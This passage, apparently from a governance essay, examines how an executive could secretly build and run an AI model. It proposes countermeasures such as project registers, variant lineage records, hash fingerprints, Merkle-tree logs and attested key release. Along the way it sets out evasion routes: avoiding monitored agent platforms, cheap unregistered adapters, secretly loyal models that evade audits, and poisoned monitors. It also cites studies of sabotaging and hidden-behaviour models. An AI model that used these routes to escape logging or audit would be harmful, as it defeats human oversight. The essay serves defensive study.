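Helpers are also unlikely to act independently. They may share a financial stake or a belief in the project, and each may stay quiet because the others do. Suppose the executive is equally likely to have picked a very loyal group, with a p of 0.1%, or a wavering one, with a p of 1.9%, so that the average is still 1%. For ten people, the chance of a leak in two years barely changes, from 18% to 17%. For 500 people, it falls from over 99.9% to about 82%, because there is an even chance that the whole group is very loyal. Shared loyalty therefore makes the biggest difference to secrets held by large groups, which are almost certain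 to leak under the simple model.

The chance of a leak also changes over time. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, describes his model as memoryless, meaning that past events don't affect the chance of a leak in the next period. In a real team they do, so a team could keep its secret easily for two years and then lose it in a week. A helper may join a project that sounds like ordinary security research and realise months later what it is for. Someone may lose a promotion or fall out with the executive. If an investigation begins, all ten may hurry to cooperate before the others do. However, people who have already done something illegal have more to lose by confessing.

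Even when someone talks, the information may not reach anyone who can stop the project. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a post by Daniel Kokotajlo, notes that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. A helper who talks must also be believed, and bold claims about AI are so common that a lone employee describing a secret model could easily sound like another enthusiast. Whistleblower protection laws may make helpers more willing to talk, but those without documents might still struggle to convince anyone.

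### Models in place of accomplices

If the leak model is right, an executive's best protection is to involve fewer people, and AI could make this much easier. Kokotajlo argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let AI research proceed with fewer people than were needed for recent secret projects such as Dragonfly and the military project Maven. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects only a few teams, plus company leaders and security staff, to know what the newest systems can do. A few dozen people would be responsible for establishing whether those systems were trustworthy.

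Models may also be less likely than people to leak secrets. A company can record everything an AI agent does, question it repeatedly and delete what it has learned. Unlike an employee, an agent does not go home, change jobs or have friends at a competitor. If agents did the work of a hundred accomplices, they might add very little to the chance of a leak. The executive could also use models to search other employees' messages for signs that someone was about to talk.

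Even modest productivity gains could have a large effect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If the same ratio held for a whole project, ten people could do work that once needed eighty. With p at 1%, the chance of a leak within two years would fall from 80% to 18%. This probably exaggerates the present effect, because code is only part of a project. But according to The Decoder, Anthropic also describes a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

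Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives some idea of how far this has gone. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the model could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervised. About 30,000 agents were working at any given time on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic also said that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area it measured. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company cautioned that the industry has no standard way of measuring automation and that using AI systems to rate AI work carries risks.

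These figures support the argument that a few people can direct a lot of work, but they do not show how few. The number of people needed to supervise 30,000 agents would be better evidence about shadow teams than the 26%. The hidden project in the imaginary company, with 1,240 tasks running at once, would be small by comparison. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's current bottleneck is human review of code. An honest company accepts that delay because it wants its code to work safely, but an executive in a hurry might skip the review and so need fewer people for the same project.

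Agents have a disadvantage for the executive because they need instructions that a computer can record, whereas Google's leaders could keep Dragonfly off paper by talking in person. Raj reports that an automated monitor checks every action by agents on Anthropic's main platform before it takes effect. In August, the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 high-priority cases from these go to people. A shadow team would have to avoid such a platform, obtain an exemption or hope that its work was not among the cases sent to people. Few people may see those cases, so it matters whether the executive chooses the reviewers.

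Whether a model keeps a secret also depends on its training. Kokotajlo says AI developers will have to decide whether a system should alert the public or the government if its leaders appear corrupt. A system trained to do so might be a risk to the executive, as a human accomplice is. A helpful-only model seems much less likely to raise the alarm.

### The staff a project still needs

Even a project with a tiny core team needs help from people who don't know its purpose. Someone has to assign the 500 accelerators and replace those that fail. Security staff may notice a new copy of the weights or an unusual exception to the access rules. The finance department pays for the electricity and may ask which budget to charge. Grimes's model leaves these people out because it covers only leaks from inside the conspiracy, by people who know enough to expose it.

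Suppose forty employees outside the secret handle some trace of the hidden project, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of noticing something wrong and successfully raising it. If the ten helpers each have a 1% chance per year of exposing the project, the total chance of exposure within two years is 45%, compared with 18% for the helpers alone. The 0.5% is an assumption, but the example shows that people outside the secret can add more to the risk of exposure than those inside it.

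Dragonfly shows that such support staff can stop a project. Google had kept a data analysis system for the project secret from members of its privacy team, who complained internally. The company had to shut the system down, which effectively ended work on the search engine, two sources told The Intercept (2018). The privacy team could stop the project because Google's executives needed a system that the team had the standing to challenge. The episode is weaker evidence that support staff can discover a secret project, because the press had already exposed Dragonfly by then.

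The protection will weaken if agents also take over infrastructure, security and accounting. Even now, a technician who sees 500 busy accelerators may accept that they belong to a confidential project, because many legitimate projects are confidential. The technician needs a way to check whether the company has approved the project.

### A register of restricted projects

A transparency rule could require the company to keep a register of restricted projects that all employees can read. Each entry would give a code name, the number of people with access and the executive who approved the restriction, without describing the work. In OpenAI's case, employees might have seen that a restricted project existed and how many colleagues worked on it, but not that it involved a new way of training models to reason.

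The register would help most when someone is asked to do something. An engineer invited to join a secret project could look it up before agreeing. The technician with the 500 accelerators or an accountant with an unexplained bill could do the same. If the project was missing, they would know something was wrong without working out what the project was for. That should make people more likely to speak up, since reporting a missing entry takes much less courage and expertise than accusing an executive of plotting to misuse AI.

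An executive could respond by registering the project under a false description. The entry might truthfully list ten people and an approver but, in its sealed part, describe the work as testing the company's defences. The register would then make the project look more legitimate. Someone who doesn't answer to the approver needs to read the sealed part and compare it with the actual work. The approver should also be someone other than the project's sponsor. Otherwise, staff could learn little from the approver's name about whether anyone had questioned the project.

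The register would pose a risk to honest companies, because a competitor that obtained it could learn that one of them had moved fifty people onto something new. A company could reduce this risk by giving headcounts as ranges and waiting a few weeks to record small changes. It should not leave out its most sensitive projects altogether, because an executive hiding a deployment would put it in that category.

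#### Expiry dates

Secrecy could also end automatically after a fixed period unless someone outside the project renewed it. Past cases suggest that twelve months would usually be long enough. Buck estimates that the secrecy around o1 lasted ten months, and says OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Kokotajlo guesses that companies typically announce a new frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists.

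An expiry date could deter a scheme if the executive and the helpers knew that colleagues would eventually read the sealed entry, though it would not stop one that took only six months. Helpers who expect colleagues to read their records next year have more reason to worry about what they write down than helpers who expect permanent secrecy. The deterrent depends on the company preserving the records and on the executive still being accountable when they are unsealed. Someone who planned to seize lasting power might expect to be beyond punishment by then.

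Some secrets, such as weaknesses in the company's security, need protection for longer. The rule could allow renewals, but each one should require a new decision and a reason that an independent reader has checked. Otherwise, the executive could keep the hidden project secret by signing the same renewal every year.

#### Staff rotation

Rotation brings new people into a project and sends others back to ordinary work. Suppose a ten-person team replaces half its members every six months. After two years, 25 people have learned the secret, and with p at 1%, the chance of a leak is 30%, compared with 18% without rotation. Newcomers may also question arrangements that the original members have stopped noticing.

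If the executive chooses the replacements, however, rotation may just produce more loyalists. The choice of people matters more than the number. If ten loyalists each have a 0.1% chance per year of reporting the project, the chance of a leak in two years is about 2%. If someone else assigns one of the ten, and that person has a 10% chance per year of reporting it, the chance rises to about 20%. A rule could require each restricted project to include at least one member whom its sponsor did not choose and cannot dismiss.

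This has drawbacks too. Some projects depend on a few specialists whom the company can't easily replace, and frequent rotation would spread the information that a policy like OpenAI's is meant to contain. Adding one independent member to the team spreads it much less. But that person must understand the work and see all of it, or the others will hold the important conversations elsewhere.

### Whether disclosure only shrinks the circle

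An executive might respond to these measures by telling fewer people. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking per year, cutting a team from fifty to ten lowers the chance of a leak within two years from 63% to 18%. On those numbers, a transparency rule that prompts such a cut could make a hidden project less likely to be exposed.

The comparison assumes that the other forty people are no longer involved at all. If they still maintain the machines, control access or pay the bills, the executive has to deceive them. At the 0.5% assumed earlier, the chance of exposure falls only to 45%. A smaller team can also get less done, unless models do the rest of the work. Before capable models existed, a rule that forced a conspiracy to shrink from hundreds of people to ten would usually have defeated it.

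Kokotajlo wants companies to inform many more people outside the circle. He suggests that they publish how well their internal models perform once the models reach certain scores, give at least ten thousand external researchers monitored access to those models, and let employees criticise the company's safety case in public without prior approval. He also wants chief executives to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret. These measures would make it harder for a whole company to hide its progress, but they would help less against one executive who keeps a variant of a known model out of the records, since the published scores and external access would cover only the models the company admits to having.

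As models replace more of the staff, headcount becomes a poor measure of what a project can do. A register that listed only a code name, a headcount and an approver would not show whether a team of ten had five accelerators or 500. Each entry therefore also needs to list the project's computing power and the models it uses, including any variants the team has made.

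## Unregistered model variants and undisclosed changes to instructions

Variants are harder to list than models because a team can make a new one in an afternoon at almost no cost. Even a small change can turn a cautious public model into one that will help plan a crime or secretly favour a particular person.

### How a variant arises

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, and it produces a new file as large as the original. A low-rank adapter is a form of fine-tuning that takes fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights as they are and stores the change in a small separate file, which the software combines with those weights when the model runs. A new system prompt is just text and requires no training.

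Models store most of their weights in large grids called matrices. A matrix W with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns contains about 67.1 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 replaces W with

W + BA

where B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together, B and A contain 2 × 16 × 8,192 = 262,144 numbers, or 0.39% as many as W. If the same ratio held throughout a model that fills two terabytes, the adapter would take up about eight gigabytes and fit on a memory stick.

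Training a variant is cheap too. It takes roughly six operations per token (a word or part of a word) for each active parameter (a weight the model uses to process that token). A model with 100 billion active parameters and 10 million tokens of training text would therefore need 6 × 10^18 operations. An accelerator performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would finish in about four hours, which would cost $8 at $2 per accelerator-hour. Failed attempts could multiply the total by a hundred, to about 400 accelerator-hours, and nobody would notice in a company that uses 72 million a month. Running the variant takes far more computing power. The hidden project in the imaginary company uses 360,000 accelerator-hours a month, so a search for unexplained computing power is much more likely to reveal a variant's use than its creation.

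Legal thresholds for modified models are far too high to cover the fine-tuning in the example. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. For a model trained with that much compute, the threshold is almost 30 million times the compute used in the example.

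Ordinary research also makes an unregistered variant easier to hide, because companies make many exploratory variants and some legitimate ones look alarming. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of one model, each with a hidden behaviour, to test methods of finding such behaviour. Anthropic's researchers have trained versions of Claude to sabotage the company. An employee who found a deceptive model might reasonably assume that it belonged to the safety team, and an executive could claim that it did.

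### Obedient models and secretly loyal ones

A helpful-only model follows the instructions of whoever is using it. An executive who gives ten trusted helpers access to such a model needs to keep other people from finding or using it, but doesn't need to hide its behaviour from the helpers. An auditor who has access to the model can easily test it by asking for something the public version refuses.

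A model with a secret loyalty is more deceptive. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines it as a model that someone has intentionally caused to advance the interests of a specific actor, called the principal, without disclosing this to its users, operators or auditors. The model may act on the loyalty only when it meets a narrow trigger, such as a password, or it may look for opportunities in every conversation. Its actions may be fixed in advance or left to its own judgment. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper on the same research programme, names AI company executives among the possible principals.

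Secret loyalty could go undisclosed even in a registered model. The executive could put the loyalty into the company's main model, which appears in the inventory with an owner, a purpose and thousands of users. Everything in the entry could be accurate, but it would omit the loyalty. Forethought warns that such a model could pass its loyalty on to later generations of models, until secretly loyal systems were working in institutions such as the military.

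*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that senior executives are unusually well placed to make an AI secretly loyal to them, because they have the necessary access and their jobs will be among the last that AI replaces. The post predicts that an attacker would wait until models can automate AI research, then have one of them do the technical work. A secretly loyal model would be less useful today because current models are less able to act on a loyalty or plant it in their successors. For the next few years, an openly obedient variant therefore seems more practical for an executive, and a register is more likely to expose it than a secretly loyal one.

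### What audits have found

Auditors have had the most success when the model was not trained to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) describes a blind test at Anthropic of five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had learned to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and two were harmless. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who normally performs such audits had two hours to review the results. He classified all five versions correctly and put the chance that each saboteur was hostile at more than 97%.

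On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, including explicit statements of intent, but lost them when it averaged scores and summarised thousands of conversations. The human found them by reading the most suspicious transcripts. An executive who could choose who read the transcripts, or persuade the company to rely on the summary, would remove much of the protection.

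Hidden behaviours are harder to find when the model has learned not to admit to them. Sheshadri and colleagues gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, one hidden behaviour each, from a set of 14. These ranged from constant flattery to a secret loyalty, which was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to generate many varied openings for the tested model to continue. These figures are generous because the investigator had ten guesses. They also average over all 14 behaviours, some of which, like flattery, appear in ordinary answers.

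The investigator's success depended heavily on how the model had learned its behaviour. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. A company that tested its auditors only on easy models could greatly overestimate their chance of catching an executive's model.

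Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied secret loyalty more directly by using adapters to train three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 to favour one politician. The models encouraged users to act on their extreme views in about 70% of test conversations where such action would help that politician, but in at most 1% of conversations where it would help a different one. Otherwise, they behaved like normal assistants.

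The auditing methods used only the models' outputs. One set of tests tried five techniques, including asking direct questions and writing the start of the model's answer, with 30 attempts for each combination of technique, model and level of knowledge. When the auditor didn't know the politician's name, the detection rate was 0%, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation triggered the loyalty. When the auditor knew the name, no technique had a detection rate above 17%, and many still found nothing. Thirty attempts are too few to establish a precise rate, but the results give little reason to trust an audit that only asks a model about its loyalties.

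A suspect's name is still useful because an auditor can compare how the model treats that person with how it treats similar people. When Lamerton and Roger supplied both the name and the trigger, one version of the model behaved loyally towards the real principal in 18% of attempts, compared with 4–8% for four other politicians. The comparison is essential because even untrained models sometimes gave answers that looked loyal.

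*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* is optimistic for this reason. It estimates that only about 25 high-priority principals need testing, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes everyone with access to training systems at the leading companies. However, an auditor must also guess the trigger. Testing 25 names with 40 possible triggers, at 20 conversations per pair, would take 20,000 conversations, about ten times as many as in the Anthropic test. Testing 2,000 names would take 1.6 million. Testing the shorter list is feasible, and it should include the company's own chief executive, but the 40 triggers may not include the right one.

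#### Access to weights and training data

Auditors may do better when they can examine more than a model's answers, but even access to the weights does not guarantee detection. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Lamerton and Roger say that inspecting the model's internal workings could recover that objective, while direct questions never did. In the AuditBench tests, however, tools that inspected internal workings did worse than the best prompting tools.

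Training data may be more revealing. Lamerton and Roger mixed the examples that taught the loyalty into ordinary conversations and had another model rate how suspicious 100 random samples looked. When one example in eight was harmful, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were harmful. When one in 32 was harmful, one of the three samples with the highest rating was. The rating model missed many harmful examples, but finding a single one would be enough to start an investigation.

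A capable attacker could disguise the training data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite a technique whose training examples look harmless even to a defender who knows the attack's purpose. An attacker could also corrupt the monitor. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, another team needed only 32 harmful examples to put a hidden weakness into a safety filter. The register should therefore include monitors as well as the models they monitor.

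### The Grok prompt changes

The best-known undisclosed changes to a deployed model's behaviour involved xAI's chatbot Grok. In February 2025, X users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat traced the discovery to screenshots from a user known as Wyatt Walls. According to Fortune (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, and that xAI reversed it once users pointed it out.

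Fortune also reported that xAI left its prompts open for users to review. But The Decoder's *X chatbot Grok 3 rebels against Musk and Trump* (2025) noted that the prompt included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said the instruction was only meant to stop Grok from including the prompt in its answers by accident.

In May, Grok began answering unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI apologised, blamed a rogue employee and published its system prompt, according to AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public*. The text of the instruction behind these answers is uncertain, because the widely quoted version came from Grok, which may have invented it. Some people suggested the instruction entered through a connected tool, in which case publishing the main prompt would not have revealed it.

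Publishing the prompt did not prevent another incident. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* reports that in July, an unauthorised change to the system prompt led Grok to make frequent antisemitic comments. Chan adds that xAI's risk management framework of 20 August still described no measures to prevent such changes. Also in July, people found that Grok 4 looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that xAI called this unintended and said it arose from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, nobody had trained Grok 4 to be loyal to Musk, but users would have had trouble distinguishing its behaviour from trained loyalty.

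None of these accounts shows that an executive ordered a change. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that Grok often contradicted Musk, including on immigration, so outsiders had reason to wonder whether someone wanted to correct it. A record of who proposed and approved each edit would have helped settle the question. A rule requiring a second person's approval would also have prevented one employee from making the February change alone.

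The Grok cases came to light because many people were using the chatbot and some were looking for its instructions. Ten helpers using a hidden model would have no reason to complain about instructions written for their own project. Instructions to internal models therefore have to be visible in the register. It should show each system prompt in full where possible, along with its past versions and any standing instructions that reach the model through other tools.

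Readers also need to know that the published prompt is the one in use. AI Futures Project relies mainly on the law and whistleblowers for this, since a company that published a false prompt would risk fraud charges and exposure by its own staff. These risks are a reasonable deterrent for a public product that many engineers maintain, but a much weaker one when only ten loyal people see the real prompt. The project also concedes that a patient company could avoid prompt disclosure by fine-tuning the behaviour into the weights. A register therefore needs a way to verify both prompts and weights.

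### Fingerprints and lineage records

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long, that serves as the file's fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing a single number in a two-terabyte model gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint as the first.

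Banerjee and Aarne propose that companies regularly compare the models they are running with reference fingerprints, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. The fingerprints would differ if someone had swapped the approved weights for a loyal variant. Chan suggests a similar check for prompts, called attestation, in which the hardware signs a report of what it is running so that outsiders can check that the prompt in use matches the published one. He says developers could commit to this in future but warns that it might slow the models down.

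A fingerprint identifies a file but does not show where it came from. To trace a model's origin, a company needs a lineage record, which lists the parent model's fingerprint, the training data, the settings and the person responsible. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers cryptographically sign such a record for each saved version. The signature lets others confirm who approved the record and that nobody has altered it since.

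Lineage records would also make audits more effective. An auditor who knows a variant's parent can compare the two models' internal workings. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research in which an AI agent that made this comparison identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than methods that only questioned the model. The auditor can also use the record to find the training data. The last training steps before deployment deserve particular attention, because later training might erase a loyalty added earlier.

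However, a signed record can still be false. An executive could list harmless training data and use different data. Retraining the model on the listed data would not show whether the record is true because, as Banerjee and Aarne note, two runs with the same data do not normally produce identical weights. The record is more trustworthy if the training software writes it from the files it reads than if a researcher fills it in afterwards.

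The table shows what a fingerprint check can and cannot detect.

| What someone does | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Alters the weights of a registered model | Mismatch, so the check detects it |
| Adds an adapter to a registered model | Match, unless the check covers adapters too |
| Changes the system prompt | Match, unless the check covers prompts too |
| Runs an exact copy of a registered model on an unlisted machine | No result, because the check does not reach the machine |
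| Runs a variant that was never registered | No result if the check covers only registered deployments |
| Registers a model that already has a secret loyalty | Match, because the file is the approved one |

Fingerprints therefore help protect a registered model from tampering but are poor at finding an unregistered one. A list of forbidden fingerprints would not help, since an executive could change one unimportant number in the model and get a new fingerprint. A list of permitted fingerprints is much more effective, provided that the servers load only models on the list. Without such servers, someone has to check the register for missing entries by other means.

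### Registering every saved variant

The safest rule would be to register every variant as soon as someone saves it, before anyone can decide that it is too sensitive to list. But if the imaginary company has 1,000 researchers who each save ten variants a day, and each entry takes five minutes, they would spend more than 800 hours a day on paperwork, equivalent to the work of about 100 full-time employees. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many security measures reduce productivity so much that companies don't adopt them.

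Automation removes most of this burden. The software that saves a variant can record its fingerprint, parent, training data, creator and time without any input from the researcher. Over 250 working days, the company would register 2.5 million variants, whose fingerprints would together take only 80 megabytes. Storing the variants themselves would take 20,000 terabytes a day if each were a full two-terabyte model. The company could keep the fingerprints of all variants but the full weights only of those it deployed. An investigator who later found a copy of a deleted variant could then match it to its entry, but nobody could examine a deleted variant if no copy survived.

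No employee could read 2.5 million entries, so the inventory for staff should be much shorter. A variant could stay in the automatic log while its creator tests it, and move to the inventory when anyone starts using it for other work. Its owner would then have to record its purpose, instructions and users. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve a new model before it goes into production, and the move to the inventory would be a natural time for that approval.

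Researchers will ask for exemptions from registration, and some would be reasonable. A company could exempt small models that can do little harm, as long as it measures the size of the complete model. Exempting small changes would be a mistake, because an eight-gigabyte adapter may be the only difference between a helpful-only model and the public one.

An exemption for variants that last less than a week would spare researchers from describing most failed experiments. But an executive could delete the hidden variant every six days and train it again for $8. The rule should therefore treat successive variants as one if they have the same parent model and similar training data. The automatic entry should also remain after the researcher deletes the file.

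The most dangerous exemptions are those based on how few people have access to a model. Many safety rules are reasonably less strict for a model with ten users than for one with ten million. A transparency rule has to cover both, because a shadow team would want a powerful model that only a few people can use. It would be safer to exempt a variant because of what it cannot do, for example if it can only answer a fixed set of test questions and has no connection to the company's other systems.

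Some entries also need to be partly secret for a time. Anthropic's blind test would have been pointless if the auditor could have looked up which models were saboteurs. The company could seal the purpose of such variants until the test ended and leave their fingerprints, owners and expiry dates visible.

Any exemption should remove only the duty to describe a variant, and the automatic entry should remain. But the software can record only the variants that pass through it. An executive who can authorise copying the weights to machines outside the normal system can fine-tune and run the model there without creating a register entry.

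## Running models without a record, and logs that reveal tampering

Even if the hidden model runs on machines outside the normal system, it is useful only if the ten helpers can send it requests. Requests to an AI company's models normally pass through several systems that can each record them, so the executive also has to prevent or delete those records.

### The path of a request

Suppose an engineer at the imaginary company asks an internal model to review some code. Her request first goes to a gateway, a server that checks who she is and whether she may use that model. The gateway can record her name, the time, the model she chose and the project that will pay. A scheduler then picks a group of accelerators with that model loaded and spare capacity, and can record which machines did the work and for how long. On those machines, a program called an inference engine uses the model's weights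 to answer her request. The engine can record exactly which weights, adapters and system prompt it used, whereas the gateway may identify the model only by name. All three send their records to a log store, where security staff can search them.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the chipmaker's guidance on running models securely, describes a similar path in which requests pass through an approved gateway and network controls, and the parties agree on logging rules beforehand. Those rules achieve little if the accelerators also accept requests that bypass these controls.

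A record can be missing because the request never went through the gateway. Researchers may connect directly to a machine for good reasons, such as testing a model that the gateway doesn't offer yet. The scheduler and the inference engine might still record the work. But if the helpers have 500 accelerators to themselves, they can run their own scheduler and engine, so nothing reaches the company's log store.

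An exemption can also switch logging off for a particular user or project, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override such controls. Some exemptions are sensible, since a team investigating a security hole may not want the details in a log that hundreds of people can search. Each exemption is a change to the system's settings, so a transparency rule can require a record of who approved it and when it ends.

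Someone who administers the log store may be able to delete or edit a record later. Most companies routinely delete old logs to save storage and protect privacy, so a gap in last year's records is weak evidence of tampering.

Finally, a record may exist, but almost nobody may be allowed to read its contents because they include personal information or confidential legal advice. An executive could bring a lawyer into the hidden project and claim legal privilege over its transcripts. Although privilege is a reason to protect what a client and a lawyer said to each other, it is a poor reason to hide that a model ran on 500 accelerators all month.

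### Making deletions visible

A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent anyone from deleting a record, but it lets outsiders detect the deletion. The simplest version is a chain of cryptographic hashes, the short fingerprints that can also identify a model's weights. Each entry in the chain combines the new record with the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here H is the hash function, rₙ is the newest record and hₙ is the newest hash. If someone edits record 500, its hash changes, and so does every later hash. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash will find that it no longer matches. But if nobody outside the company kept a copy, an administrator can edit the record and recalculate the rest of the chain.

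A chain is also slow to check. To prove that one old record belongs to the chain, the company has to supply a hash for every later record. With a billion records and 32 bytes per hash, the proof could reach 32 gigabytes.

A Merkle tree makes the proof far smaller. The software hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It keeps pairing and hashing the results until only one hash, the root, remains. With eight records, the eight hashes become four, then two, then the root. A change to any record changes the root.

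Suppose an auditor has the root and wants to know whether record 3 is in the log. The company gives her an inclusion proof, which consists of three hashes covering record 4, records 1–2 and records 5–8. She hashes record 3 and combines the result with the hash of record 4. She combines that with the hash of records 1–2, and then with the hash of records 5–8. If the result matches the root, record 3 is in the log. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof, so a log with n records needs about log₂ n hashes. A log with a billion records needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

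The auditor can also check that the log has only grown. Suppose the company gave her a root when the log had four records, and another when it had eight. The old root is the hash of records 1–4, which make up half of the new tree. The company sends her the hash of records 5–8, and she combines it with the old root. If the result is the new root, nobody has changed or removed the first four records. Other log sizes can require a few more hashes, but even for a billion records this consistency proof takes about a kilobyte.

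These proofs protect a record only after someone outside the company has received a root that covers it. If the company releases a root once a day, an administrator has until the end of the day to alter that day's records. Releasing one every minute leaves much less time and would produce only about 17 megabytes of roots a year.

The company can still delete old content for privacy. It keeps the hash of each deleted record in the tree, so auditors can see that a record is gone and ask whether the company's retention policy allowed the deletion.

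### Stopping a company from keeping two logs

An executive could order two versions of the log, one for staff that omits the hidden project and one for a regulator that includes it under a harmless description. Staff and the regulator would each have a valid root and receive valid proofs, so neither would notice anything wrong unless they compared roots.

Outside organisations called witnesses can compare the roots. Each witness receives every new root with a consistency proof, checks it against the last root it signed, and signs the new one if the proof is valid. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. If there are five witnesses and readers require four signatures, two conflicting versions of the log would need eight signatures in total, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. An honest witness would refuse to sign the second version, because the company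 could not produce a valid proof linking it to the version the witness had already signed.

Witnesses see only hashes, so a university or even a competitor could serve as one without learning what the company uses its models for. For the same reason, witnesses can't tell whether a record is true.

### How web browsers made logging hard to avoid

A tamper-evident log can show that every entry has survived, but it can't reveal a request that nobody recorded. If the ten helpers run their model on separate machines, the company's log could pass every check and contain nothing about what they did.

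The web had a similar problem. When someone visits a website, the browser checks the site's certificate, a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that domain. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates. If an authority issued a certificate for google.com to a criminal, the criminal could impersonate Google, and Google might never find out.

Certificate Transparency is a system of public, tamper-evident logs of certificates. A certificate authority submits a certificate to a log and receives a signed receipt. Browsers that enforce the system reject certificates that lack proof of logging, or warn the user about them. An authority can still issue a certificate secretly, but it is of little use in those browsers. Domain owners can also search the logs for certificates they never requested.

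In 2015, this exposed a problem at Symantec, then a certificate authority. SecurityWeek reported that the logs contained a certificate for a Google domain that Google had neither requested nor authorised. It was an extended-validation certificate, a type that involves stricter identity checks, and Chrome required all such certificates issued after 1 January 2015 to be logged. Symantec's first audit found 23 unauthorised test certificates, covering six domains owned by Google, seven by Opera and ten by three other organisations. Symantec said its internal testing team had issued them and that they had put nobody at risk.

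According to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015), Google's engineers then found several more questionable certificates using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec did another audit and found a further 164 certificates covering 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered, which brought the total to 2,645. The first audit had found less than 1% of them.

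The certificates for unregistered domains were less serious because they didn't impersonate an existing website. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, notes that Symantec claimed the rules had allowed these certificates until April 2014, although it kept issuing them after that. Even excluding them, Symantec's first audit found only 23 of the remaining 187 certificates. Outsiders with a partial public log did a better job than Symantec, which had full access to its own systems.

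The log was partial because Chrome's requirement covered only one type of certificate. Mozilla dates the improper testing to 2009, and Sleevi thought logging ordinary certificates might have exposed it sooner. Google therefore required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016, and said Chrome might show warnings for new certificates that didn't comply. It also required an outside audit that included checking whether Symantec's internal logs were reasonably protected against modification and deletion. The errors continued despite the logging. Symantec fired the staff responsible but later issued another batch of improper certificates, according to iTnews' *Symantec in another bogus digital certs blunder*.

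### Releasing keys only to servers that log

The browser's refusal works because the authority doesn't control the browser. No such independent check exists for a hidden model, because the helpers will accept answers from an unlogged server. A rule could instead control access to a readable copy of the weights, which the helpers can't do without.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes a way to do this. In this design, the weights stay encrypted in storage, and a separate key service holds the key. Servers decrypt the weights only inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the machine whose memory even the operating system can't read.

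When a server starts, its hardware produces a signed attestation containing hashes of the software it is about to run and a temporary public key the server has just created. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved software. If they match, the service uses the temporary public key to encrypt the key that unlocks the model weights, then sends the encrypted key to the server. Only the protected part of that server can decrypt it.

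The accelerators need protection too. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's H100 is the company's first accelerator that can encrypt and isolate all the code and data on the chip. The CPU beside it also handles the weights and the user's text, so it needs its own protected environment.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic mainly wanted to stop thieves from taking weights and operators from reading customers' data. But a transparency rule could use the same mechanism by approving only software that logs every use. The key service would then enforce logging, as browsers do for website certificates.

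*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) suggests a similar way to prevent misuse, in which every request would have to go through access controls, safety filters and audit logging before the model could answer it.

The people who run a data centre can always block its network, as NVIDIA acknowledges, so an executive could have them stop log entries from leaving a server. The approved software should therefore refuse further requests until it receives a signed receipt from the log.

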